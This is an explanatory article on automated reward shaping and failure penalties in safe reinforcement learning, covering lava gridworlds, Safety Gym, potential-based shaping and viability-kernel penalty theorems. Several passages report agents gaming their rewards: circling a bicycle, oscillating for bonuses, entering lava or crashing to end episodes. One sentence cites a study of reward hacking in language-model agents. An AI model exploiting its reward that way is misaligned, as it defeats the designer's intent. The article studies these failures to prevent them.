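# Automated reward shaping for reinforcement learning in dangerous environments

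## Unsafe states, rewards and penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The agent learns only from the reward, so a harm that the designer leaves out of it has no influence on what the agent learns. Designers therefore often subtract an amount, the *penalty*, from the reward when the agent enters a harmful situation or comes near one. This is a form of *reward shaping*, which means adding terms to the reward to speed up learning or change which behaviour is best. Choosing a penalty by hand is difficult, and several families of methods now automate part of the work.

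### A walk past lava

In a small example grid, the agent starts at S and has to reach the goal G. The cells marked L contain lava.

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  L  .  .
S  .  L  .  G
```

The agent occupies one cell at a time and can move up, down, left or right. A move against the outer wall leaves it where it was. Its cell is the *state*, each move is an *action*, and one run from S to the goal, or to a time limit, is an *episode*. For a real robot, the state would also include speed and anything else that affects what happens next. After each action the agent receives a *task reward*, a number that scores how well it does its job, without any added safety term. The rewards here follow *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which gives +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every time step, and stops an episode after 100 steps. For now, we assume that lava damages the agent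 without stopping it, and that the damage does not affect the task reward.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A policy that walks straight right reaches G in four moves, through one cell of lava, for a return of 50 − 4 = 46. A policy that climbs to the top row and comes down on the far side takes eight moves, for a return of 42. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Without discounting, the value under the detour policy is 42 at S and 49 in the cell just left of G.

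The agent starts with no information about these numbers, so it has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which is called *exploration*. In *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023), for example, an agent training on a custom lava grid picks a random action one time in ten. An agent that learns only from its own experience must touch the lava before it can learn to avoid it. This harms nobody in a grid, but OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, describes a more dangerous case in which a factory robot arm flails at random early in training while people work nearby.

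### Unsafe, danger and doomed states

An *unsafe state* is one that the designer wants the agent to enter rarely or never, such as a lava cell. A *danger state* is within a few steps of an unsafe state but is not itself unsafe. An example is the cell to the left of the lava, where the agent can still turn round. A *doomed state* is one from which every sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state, although it is not yet unsafe itself.

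*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) illustrates doomed states with a car approaching a pedestrian. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 60 metres ahead, the car is in a danger state because it will reach the pedestrian in three seconds at its current speed, but it can still stop. At 30 metres it is doomed, because even under full braking it will hit the pedestrian two seconds later at 10 metres per second. A doomed state this close to the harm is also a danger state, but most danger states are not doomed. The lava grid has no doomed states because the agent can always walk back.

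Thomas and colleagues call a doomed state "irrecoverable", meaning that it is not itself unsafe but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. They ask the engineer to list only the unsafe states, because identifying the doomed ones would require knowing how the system moves. They also assume that a doomed state leads to an unsafe one within some fixed number of steps. This is a mild assumption for the car, because its stopping time limits how far ahead anyone has to look.

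A car penalized only for collisions can still learn to brake early, because the value function carries the penalty backwards. A state that always leads to a collision acquires a low value, and then so do the actions that lead to it. But the agent has to experience collisions, real or simulated, before those values fall.

### The hand-set penalty problem

If the designer subtracts a penalty p each time the agent enters lava, the straight walk earns 46 − p and the detour still earns 42. With p = 3, the straight walk earns 43, so an agent that learns perfectly will walk through the lava every time. The detour is the best policy only if p is greater than 4.

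The threshold of 4 depends on this grid and these rewards, and small changes move it. If each step costs 3 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 12. Discounting also raises it, because reaching the goal early then counts for more. With γ = 0.9, the straight walk is worth about 33.0 before the penalty and the detour about 18.2, so the penalty has to exceed roughly 16.4. If a designer had tested a penalty of 5 and settled on it, either change would send the agent back into the lava, even though neither setting seems related to safety.

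Many test grids end the episode when the agent touches lava. The agent has no reason to enter the lava deliberately when the goal gives a reward of 50. But suppose the goal gives no reward and the designer relies on the −1 per step to make the agent finish quickly. Entering the lava ends the episode after two moves, for a return of −2 − p, where p is the lava penalty, while the detour to the goal returns −8. The best policy is therefore to enter the lava whenever p is below 6. Nangue Tasse and colleagues show the same problem in a chain of four states. When moves are deterministic and the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than the penalty for an ordinary step, the best policy goes straight into the unsafe state.

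In the grid above, a very large penalty keeps the intended policy optimal but can prevent the agent from learning it. Suppose p = 1000 and an agent halfway through training attempts the detour but enters lava on 15 per cent of its walks. Its average return is about 42 − 150 = −108, whereas pushing against the wall in the starting corner until time runs out earns −100. Staying put is therefore the better policy for an agent of that skill, but it gives the agent little of the practice it needs to improve. With p = 10, the same agent averages about 40 when it attempts the detour, so it has reason to keep trying.

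In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) report that when a robot must reach a target among obstacles, low collision penalties lead to reckless movement and high ones discourage exploration. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for lava from 0 to 5 on a grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.1 per step. Small lava penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, and large ones made learning slower. The case against small penalties is firmer because it can be shown by calculating the best policy, whereas the harm from large penalties depends on the learning algorithm and on how the agent explores.

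Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer usually knows what level of safety is required, but cannot convert that level into the right penalty and check the answer before training. In practice the designer guesses a penalty, trains an agent, looks at what it does and guesses again. Each guess requires a full training run, and if training takes place in the real world, each bad guess also causes some accidents.

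### Penalties, limits and blocked actions

A penalty in the reward is one of three common ways to express a safety requirement. The designer can also record a *cost* separately from the reward, such as 1 for each step in lava, and look for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays under a set limit. The third way is to put a mechanism between the agent and the world that blocks or corrects actions before they take effect. On the grid, it would block the move "right" in the cell beside the lava. Pham and colleagues use such a mechanism with robots. It replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that satisfies a set of constraints, which are learned from examples of actions after which the agent could or could not recover. This approach offers the most direct protection but needs the most advance knowledge. The mechanism has to detect when the agent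 is approaching a doomed state as well as an unsafe one, because intervening one metre before the pedestrian is too late for the car.

Researchers disagree about whether a penalty or a limit is the better choice. Ray and colleagues argue that a designer should specify how well to do the job separately from what never to do, and that a single reward mixes the two. They also expect a cost function for striking a human to carry over from one task to another, unlike a reward for assembling widgets. Nangue Tasse and colleagues reply that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward, and that the limits researchers usually choose are loose enough to permit frequent violations. They prefer a single reward that includes the right penalty.

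These positions are closer than they sound. OpenAI illustrates the use of a limit with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine never changes and trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a limit, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. The fine is still a penalty, but the training procedure sets it instead of the designer.

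### What "automated" means

Some methods compute the size of the penalty for the designer. Thomas and colleagues derive it from the range of the task reward, the discount factor and the number of steps between harm becoming unavoidable and harm occurring. Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate it from its own value function as it learns. Other methods adjust the weight on a cost during training, as with the collision penalty.

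Other methods determine which states to penalize. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a binary search to label states as reversible or irreversible, and gives any move into an irreversible state a reward slightly below the lowest task reward. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) trains a second value function, a "safety critic", to estimate how likely the current policy is to fail later.

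Most of these methods still require human input. The method from Thomas and colleagues requires a list of unsafe states, and the self-driving car requires an acceptable collision rate. A method that computes a perfect penalty for lava still won't protect the agent from a hazard that nobody marked as unsafe.

### Lava grids and Safety Gym

Two kinds of test environment recur in this literature. Lava grids are small enough for a researcher to calculate the best policy exactly and compare it with what the agent learned. They share a look and little else, because each designer picks different rewards:

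| Source | Goal | Lava | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) | +1 | −1 | 0 if time runs out |
| Nangue Tasse and colleagues | +1 | learned penalty | −0.1 per step |
| *Beyond Human Preferences* (2024), on the MiniGrid LavaGap task | between 0.1 and 1, more for a faster finish | 0 | 0 if time runs out |

On the LavaGap task, the agent receives the same reward for burning as for running out of time, so it has no incentive to prefer the harmless failure. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also make the ground slippery by replacing the agent's chosen move with a random one with probability 0.25, which makes it risky to walk beside lava. Lava grids are still used for newer kinds of agent, such as language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions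 of the 2017 grids, and in one episode a model moved up into a lava tile after wrongly concluding that it was below the gap.

Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues built at OpenAI, is much closer to robotics. It runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo and has three robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat plane, Car, which has two driven wheels, and the four-legged Doggo. The robot must reach a goal position, press a highlighted button or push a box to a target. The unsafe elements are hazards (circles on the floor that do not block the robot), fragile vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each pairing of robot and task comes in three versions, with no unsafe elements, some or many, which makes 27 environments, 18 of them with unsafe elements. The layout changes at random every episode, so memorising one route does not help. By default, the environment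 reports a cost separately from the reward, which is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. The designer sets the limit on this cost. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) counts Safety Gym among the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning.

Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), rebuilt the suite because the software link between Safety Gym and MuJoCo had lost support after 2021. It added two robots, tasks with several agents, tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, tasks that assign a cost to speed, and 16 algorithms. A comparison of implementations in the paper set the cost limit at 25. For a robot among hazards, this allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, so an agent can satisfy the limit and still drive through a hazard in every episode.

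Researchers report return to measure task performance. For safety, they report either the *failure rate*, the share of episodes that contain or end in an unsafe state, or the *cumulative cost*, the sum of all costs over an episode or the whole of training. Agents can rank differently on these two safety measures. Over ten episodes, an agent that enters a hazard for one step in each episode has a failure rate of 100 per cent and a cumulative cost of 10, while an agent that stays in a hazard for 50 steps in a single episode has a failure rate of 10 per cent and a cumulative cost of 50. If the first unsafe step ends the episode, as in the altered Safety Gym task that Nangue Tasse and colleagues use, the two measures give the same information.

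Ray and colleagues also report the cost rate, the total cost in training divided by the total number of steps, to count harm done before the agent became competent. They concede that a run that alternates between safe and unsafe phases can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

An agent that never moves has a perfect safety record on all these measures, and benchmarks differ in how they score it. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* counts running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching lava as an unacceptable one. Leike and colleagues score safety and task success together, and accept that an idle agent may score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

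## Shaping that speeds up learning and shaping that changes the goal

Reward shaping can speed up learning or change which policy is best. A term meant only to help the agent learn, such as a reward for progress towards the goal, can accidentally change the best policy. Shaping can also fail to change the best policy when the designer wants it to.

The standard example of shaping that accidentally changes the goal is a 1998 bicycle experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quote their account, in which the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point because it could collect reward by circling.

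The same thing happens on the lava grid if every move to the right earns a bonus of 4. The straight walk to G now returns 46 + 16 = 62. An agent that steps right and left between the first two cells until time runs out receives 3 for each step right and −1 for each step left. It does this fifty times, for a return of 100.

### Paying for differences in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), known as its *potential*, and adds the following amount to the reward for a move from s to s′:

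F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, this is the change in score. Suppose the score of a cell on the lava grid is minus its distance from G in moves, ignoring the lava, so that S scores −4 and G scores 0. A move towards G earns 1 and a move away loses 1, so stepping right and then left earns nothing extra. The straight walk gains 4 in total. The detour also gains 4, because it loses 2 on the climb and gains 6 afterwards. The return rises from 46 to 50 for the straight walk and from 42 to 46 for the detour, so the straight walk is still ahead by 4.

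The totals agree because the scores in between cancel. Over three moves without discounting, the added rewards are:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

With discounting, the sum over N moves is γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The factor γ in the formula ensures that the score added when the agent enters a state cancels the score subtracted one step later. If the last state has a score of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same holds if the episode never ends and the scores are bounded, because γ^N shrinks towards zero. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount.

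The theorem of Ng and colleagues is that shaping of this form leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Klassen's slides prove it with action values. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent can obtain after taking action a in state s. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to the expected immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the best next action:

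Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, so the new action values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted score depends only on the state, so the ranking of actions does not change. The same identity holds for the value of any policy, so a policy within 1 of the best return under the shaped reward is also within 1 of the best under the task reward.

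Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, which Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*: no other form of shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every environment. Other additions can still be harmless in a particular environment. On our grid, for example, the straight walk remains the best policy even with a bonus of 1 for entering lava. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the best policies.

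### A low score beside the lava

Suppose a designer tries to protect the agent by giving the cell to the left of the lava a score of −100 and every other cell a score of 0. The agent loses 100 points when it enters that cell and gets them back when it leaves.

| Route | Task reward only | Score of −100 on the cell | Penalty of 100 for entering the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the lava | 46 | 46 | −54 |
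| Detour along the top row | 42 | 42 | 42 |

On the straight walk, the agent gets the refund when it moves into the lava, so it receives −1 + 100 = 99 for that move. Discounting does not help, because with γ = 0.9 the agent loses 90 on entry and receives 100 one step later, which is worth 90 at the time of entry.

No other choice of scores would make the detour best. The task reward ranks the straight walk above the detour, and potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both returns because both routes start at S and end at G. An agent that learns perfectly from the shaped reward therefore still walks through the lava. To change that, the designer needs a term that adds more to the detour's return than to the straight walk's, and such a term changes the objective. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the rest of the agent's behaviour stays the same, so the designer has to justify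 the size of the term.

Some researchers change the objective deliberately. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) treats this as an optimisation problem. The designer rules out certain actions in certain states and looks for the smallest change to the reward that makes an optimal agent adopt a permitted policy that still performs well. On the grid, a lava penalty just above the threshold of 4 is enough.

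Potential-based shaping is still useful when the task reward already favours the safe route but the agent takes too long to find it. The designer has to check which case applies, because the same score can be used in the reward in two ways. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains for walking robots that direct shaping adds the score to the reward at every step, whereas potential-based shaping rewards only improvement in the score. A term based on the distance to an obstacle can therefore change the best policy under direct shaping but not under potential-based shaping.

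### States where the episode ends

After the cancellation, the shaped return of an episode of N moves is the original return plus γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), as Grześ (2017) writes it in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Of the two added terms, the agent can influence only γ^N Φ(s_N), because its actions determine where the episode ends but not where it starts. If end states have different scores, the agent has a reason to prefer the ones with high scores.

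His counterexample has two end states, each one move away. One gives a reward of 0 and has a score of 1000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a score of 10. The shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but this does not solve the problem, because differences between the scores of the states just before the end would remain. Setting the score of the last state to zero solves it, because the final move then cancels the shaping reward the agent has built up.

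In the variant of the grid where the goal gives no reward and lava ends the episode, walking into the lava returns −2 and the detour returns −8. If the lava has a score of −100 and the designer does not reset it to zero, the return for entering the lava falls to −102 and the detour becomes the best policy. The agent never regains the 100 it loses, so the score works like an ordinary penalty of 100 on the final move, or 100γ with discounting. If the designer does reset the score to zero, as the theorem requires, the agent goes back to walking into the lava.

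The zero-score condition also applies when an episode runs out of time. Suppose the designer gives the top-left corner, far from the lava, a score of 200 and keeps it at the 100-step limit. An agent that waits in the corner until time runs out earns −100 + 200 = 100, which beats both routes to the goal. Grześ therefore requires a score of zero for the state in which an episode stops, although the same state can keep its normal score in episodes that pass through it.

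Müller and Kudenko (2025) conclude in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the incentive to end in a goal state rather than another end state has to come from the original reward. The same applies to the incentive to fail harmlessly rather than harmfully. On the LavaGap task, where burning and running out of time both earn 0, potential-based shaping cannot give the agent a lasting reason to prefer running out of time.

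### Real learners and changing scores

The theorem concerns the best policy, but a real agent may stop training long before it finds that policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for an agent that stores one value per state and action, adding the shaping reward leads to the same updates as adding Φ(s) to the initial values. A low score beside the lava can therefore discourage an inexperienced agent from going there. But if the task reward favours the lava route, that caution reflects incomplete learning, and further training will tend to remove it.

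How much the hint helps depends on details that the theorem does not cover, including the agent's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent on a 25-by-25 grid and used the best possible hint, the true value of each state, as the score. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were all 0, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

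They also point out that a score that falls gradually can give misleading signals. With γ = 0.9, a move from a state with a score of −100 to one with −105 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−105) + 100 = 5.5, even though the score is worse. Later penalties cancel this gain, but an agent at the start of training has only the immediate reward to guide it. If low scores mark danger, the agent can be rewarded for a small step towards it.

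Adding the same constant to every score except those of end states cannot change the best policy, but Müller and Kudenko used such a shift to improve learning, including on two standard control tasks with neural networks. Because the end states stay at zero, the shift can also make all of them look bad early in training, or make all of them look attractive, including lava if touching it ends the episode.

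The original proof also assumed that scores stay fixed, but a designer may want to update them as the agent learns. Suppose the cell beside the lava has a score of −100 when the agent enters and −20 when it leaves. If each move uses one table of scores throughout, the agent pays 100 and gets back 20, and the missing 80 acts as a penalty that nobody chose. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, restored the cancellation by attaching a time to each score:

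F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

When the agent arrives in a state, the state's current score is now subtracted from its reward, and that same score is added back on the next move. End states still need a score of zero.

Bahrpeyma warns that common training methods can break this pairing. Many algorithms store past moves and train on them repeatedly. If the program keeps the old score for the state the agent left but recalculates the score for the state it reached, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current table restores ordinary potential-based shaping at that moment, but the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it will learn. The guarantee is weaker still when the score depends on the agent's own estimates, such as a learned prediction of danger. It then applies to an enlarged problem whose state includes those estimates,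 and Bahrpeyma cautions against claiming it for the original task.

### Two meanings of "safe shaping"

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) use "safe" for shaping that is guaranteed not to harm learning, and they note that this differs from the everyday sense of avoiding harm to people or property. Bahrpeyma also uses "safety" for results that leave the task's solution unchanged.

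The two meanings of "safe" can conflict. The score of −100 beside the lava is safe in the technical sense, but an agent that learns from it still enters the lava. A penalty of 10 for entering lava keeps the agent out, even though it has no such technical guarantee. Shaping described as safe in a paper may therefore do nothing to prevent accidents.

Knox and colleagues also define shaping narrowly, as only those added reward terms that hint at how to achieve the outcomes people want. The true reward measures the outcomes themselves. A penalty for hitting a pedestrian is part of the true reward because the collision is itself the harm. A penalty for leaving the centre of the lane is shaping because drivers sometimes have good reason to leave it.

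They applied this distinction to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, checking the components of each reward for hints about behaviour. They were confident that 13 of the rewards included shaping, and considered another 2 arguable. The hints included passing other vehicles, steering straight and not changing lanes, although a driver may need to change lanes to keep away from an unpredictable pedestrian. They acknowledge that the classification is partly subjective, because the publications did not always state a true objective. Eight of the 13 rewards came from the 10 papers they examined in detail, and none of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy.

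Knox and colleagues then compared the returns from two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Nine of the 10 papers gave enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of those nine, the trip that ended in a crash earned more. An agent that perfectly optimized one of those seven rewards would choose a guaranteed crash over staying parked.

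The other two rewards failed a stricter test, based on the crash rate at which parking becomes a better choice than driving. If a successful trip earns 10, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −20, driving is better as long as fewer than one trip in three ends in a crash. Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would have favoured driving at 2,000 times the team's rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.

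These numbers came largely from guesswork. Researchers described to Knox and colleagues how they had designed the rewards in eight publications, and in every case they had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. This tuning can hide a bad reward, because an agent that has not fully learned to maximize the reward may drive better than one that has.

With a much larger collision penalty, an unskilled agent might learn never to move, as the agent on the lava grid did with a penalty of 1000. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the full penalty in the true reward but starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the agent improves. The reduction is temporary shaping, and once it ends the agent learns from the true reward. The designer still has to know how large the full penalty should be.

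## How large a penalty must be when danger can be avoided

A sufficient penalty is easiest to calculate when each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe. The designer can then calculate a penalty before training from a few facts about the environment, without needing a list of the doomed states.

### The best unsafe return against the worst safe return

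Thomas and colleagues compare two extreme cases. Task rewards lie between r_min and r_max, continue forever, and are discounted by γ. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every later step. An action counts as unsafe if it leads to an unsafe or doomed state. They assume that the violation follows within H steps of an unsafe action.

At best, an agent that takes an unsafe action earns r_max for H steps and −C from then on. Its return is at most:

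[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

At worst, an agent that stays safe earns r_min forever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). If the first amount is smaller than the second, no unsafe action can be the best choice. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for C gives the bound:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 1/0.99^H − 1 per step. These penalties look small because they apply at every step forever, so the table also gives the equivalent single penalty on entry.

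| Steps until harm (H) | C must exceed | Equivalent single charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | about 15,100 |

The derivation has a small error in the exponent, which should be H + 1 because the paper's assumption counts H from the doomed state and the agent needs one step to get there. The correction raises the bound for H = 10 from 0.106 to 0.117.

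The bound guarantees safety, but a smaller penalty is often enough. On the lava grid with γ = 0.9, a move earns between −1 and 49, and lava is one step away, so the bound requires C to exceed 50/0.9 − 49, or about 6.6. But if lava traps the agent, no penalty is necessary, because an agent that walks into it already misses out on the 50 for reaching the goal. The bound is higher because it also covers an agent that earns 49 on its way into the lava and would otherwise earn −1 forever.

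The level of the rewards matters as well as their range. If they run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the required C for H = 10 rises from 0.11 to 1.11. Negative rewards make failure more attractive, as they did on the lava grid when the goal gave no reward and lava ended the episode. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same problem in a simulated robot. A penalty of 0.0001 on acceleration made the robot's movements smoother, but a larger penalty led the agent to learn to end the episode by colliding immediately.

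### Why delayed harm needs a larger penalty

Delay weakens a penalty because the agent keeps collecting rewards until the harm occurs and because discounting shrinks the penalty. With γ = 0.99, the sum C + r_max must grow by about 1 per cent for each extra step of delay, so it doubles roughly every 69 steps.

The required penalty therefore depends on how often the agent makes decisions, which seems unrelated to safety. A car with a top speed of 20 metres per second and the brakes described earlier needs up to four seconds to stop, so a car that can no longer avoid a collision can delay it for almost four seconds. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, H is 40 and C must exceed about 0.5. At a hundred decisions a second, H is 400 and C must exceed about 55, although the car and the road are the same. Raising γ to 0.999 keeps the discount per second almost the same as it was at ten decisions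 a second, and lowers the threshold for C back to about 0.5.

### The viability kernel and the penalty theorem

A designer wants the agent to avoid unsafe actions and to do its job as well as safety permits. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a large enough penalty achieves both.

Their argument rests on the *viability kernel*, the set of all states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. For the car approaching a pedestrian, the kernel contains every combination of speed v and distance d at which the car can still stop, which requires d > v²/10. All states outside the kernel are either unsafe or doomed.

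The designer wants to find the policy with the highest return among those that never fail, which is a constrained problem. The penalised problem drops the constraint and instead subtracts a single penalty p when the agent fails. If the agent fails at step t, the penalty lowers the return by γ^t p.

The theorem assumes that an agent outside the kernel fails within some fixed time T. Then there is a finite threshold p* such that, for any penalty above it, however large, every optimal policy in the penalised problem is also optimal in the constrained problem. With such a penalty, an agent that learns perfectly and starts inside the kernel never fails, and it earns as much as any safe agent can.

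The proof compares the values of states inside and outside the kernel. An agent outside the kernel incurs a discounted penalty of at least γ^T p, so the value of every state there falls without limit as p rises. Inside the kernel, the value of a state is at least the return of a safe policy, which doesn't depend on p because a safe policy never incurs the penalty. At some finite p, therefore, leaving the kernel is worse than staying, even in the least favourable case. Any policy that would leave can then be improved by following it until the last moment inside the kernel and acting safely from there.

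By the same reasoning, a larger penalty does no harm. Safe policies never incur it, so it cannot change how they rank against each other. Unlike potential-based shaping, though, a failure penalty can change which policy is best overall.

For environments with separate time steps, the paper gives a sufficient threshold:

p* = [R_U(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T

R_U is the highest reward available outside the kernel. R_in is the lowest reward for a move that ends inside the kernel, and R_out is the highest reward for any other move. V_min is the best safe policy's lowest value in the kernel.

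With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, T = 10 and V_min = 0, the threshold is 12.7. The inequality from Thomas and colleagues, with the corrected exponent, gives a one-time penalty of 11.7. The threshold is higher by 1 only because in its formula the agent also receives a reward on the step where it fails, so the two results agree in the worst case.

The formula for p* can give a much lower threshold than the inequality because it uses V_min instead of assuming that a safe agent earns the minimum reward forever. In this example, the threshold falls to zero or below if a safe agent can earn at least 11.5 from every state in the kernel. But finding V_min requires solving the constrained problem first. Massiani and colleagues accept that designers often cannot calculate the threshold, and they present the formula mainly as a guide to what raises or lowers that threshold.

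### What moves the threshold

One of their examples is a robot moving at 0.2 metres per second on a shelf one metre long. It earns −1 per second on the shelf, 0 once it reaches the far end and +1 per second while falling off the near edge. It fails when it hits the ground. Without discounting, a robot at the near edge loses 5 by crossing to the far end and gains 1 from a one-second fall, so the penalty for failure must exceed 6 to make crossing the better choice.

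In the discounted version, a reward t seconds ahead has a weight of e^(−t/τ), where a larger τ means a more far-sighted agent. For a one-second fall, the required penalty is about 59 when τ is 0.2, 4.4 when τ is 1 and 5.4 when τ is 10. The penalty is highest for the short-sighted agent because it heavily discounts the impact at the end of the fall. It rises slightly between τ = 1 and τ = 10 because a far-sighted agent gives full weight to the impact, but also to the five unpleasant seconds of crossing the shelf. The length of the fall has a stronger effect. With τ = 1, lengthening the fall from one second to two raises the required penalty from 4.4 to 13.7.

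Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain. If the designer penalises the robot for going over the edge rather than for hitting the ground, the delay disappears. With τ = 1, the penalty then only has to exceed about 1.6 for a one-second fall and 1.9 for a two-second fall. However, the designer must know where the edge of the kernel is, which is obvious for a shelf but rarely for a car or a walking robot.

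The second example is a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. If the satellite earns a reward of 1 at its target position with no radial speed, and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero is sufficient. A designer might reasonably make this reward easier to find by giving 1 whenever the satellite is near the right distance, whatever its speed. The required penalty then rises to 111, because the satellite also collects the reward while passing through the right distance too fast to avoid failure. Punishing high speed and thruster use instead requires a penalty of 136, because safe states then have negative values.

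Only rewards outside the kernel and punishments inside it can raise the threshold. A designer who adds a hint to the reward may therefore also have to increase the failure penalty.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem covers only the failures that the designer has listed. A sufficient penalty exists whether or not the designer knows the viability kernel, but the designer needs some estimate of the kernel to calculate such a penalty or to penalise failure early. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates such regions by training classifiers on recorded data to identify states from which the agent can stay safe for a limited time. An error in that estimate would carry over into any penalty based on it.

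The fixed limit on the time to failure can also be a problem. Smooth mathematical models often contain states just outside the kernel from which failure takes arbitrarily long. In a common model of walking, for example, a robot could take infinitely many steps before an unavoidable fall. Massiani and colleagues reply that such models are inaccurate near the boundary, and that real robots and people who can avoid a fall at all can usually stop within two steps. This defence is reasonable for walking, but it has to be made again for each new system.

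A more serious limitation is that the theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find and remember an invisible path across a grid. Success gave a reward of 1, and a step off the path sent the agent back. Six network designs succeeded in 6 to 20 per cent of trials. Adding a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path does not change the best policy, but it reduced the success rate of all six to zero.

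A bonus for unfamiliar observations restored the five designs with memory to between 17 and 58 per cent, close to their results with the same bonus and no penalty. The grid contained no real danger, so the experiment provides little evidence about failure rates. It shows that even a tiny penalty can stop an agent from learning a policy that remains optimal despite the penalty. In a dangerous environment, the same bonus could reward the agent for visiting hazards it has not seen before.

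The proof treats the values inside and outside the kernel as independent, but a neural network uses the same weights for both. Training it to assign very low values to doomed states can therefore distort its estimates for safe states nearby. *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network estimates the values.

If the agent starts outside the kernel, no penalty can prevent the failure. When a car can no longer avoid hitting a pedestrian, a fixed collision penalty gives it an incentive to delay the impact, because discounting shrinks later penalties. But the penalty is the same at 5 metres per second as at 20, so the car has no direct incentive to reduce its impact speed.

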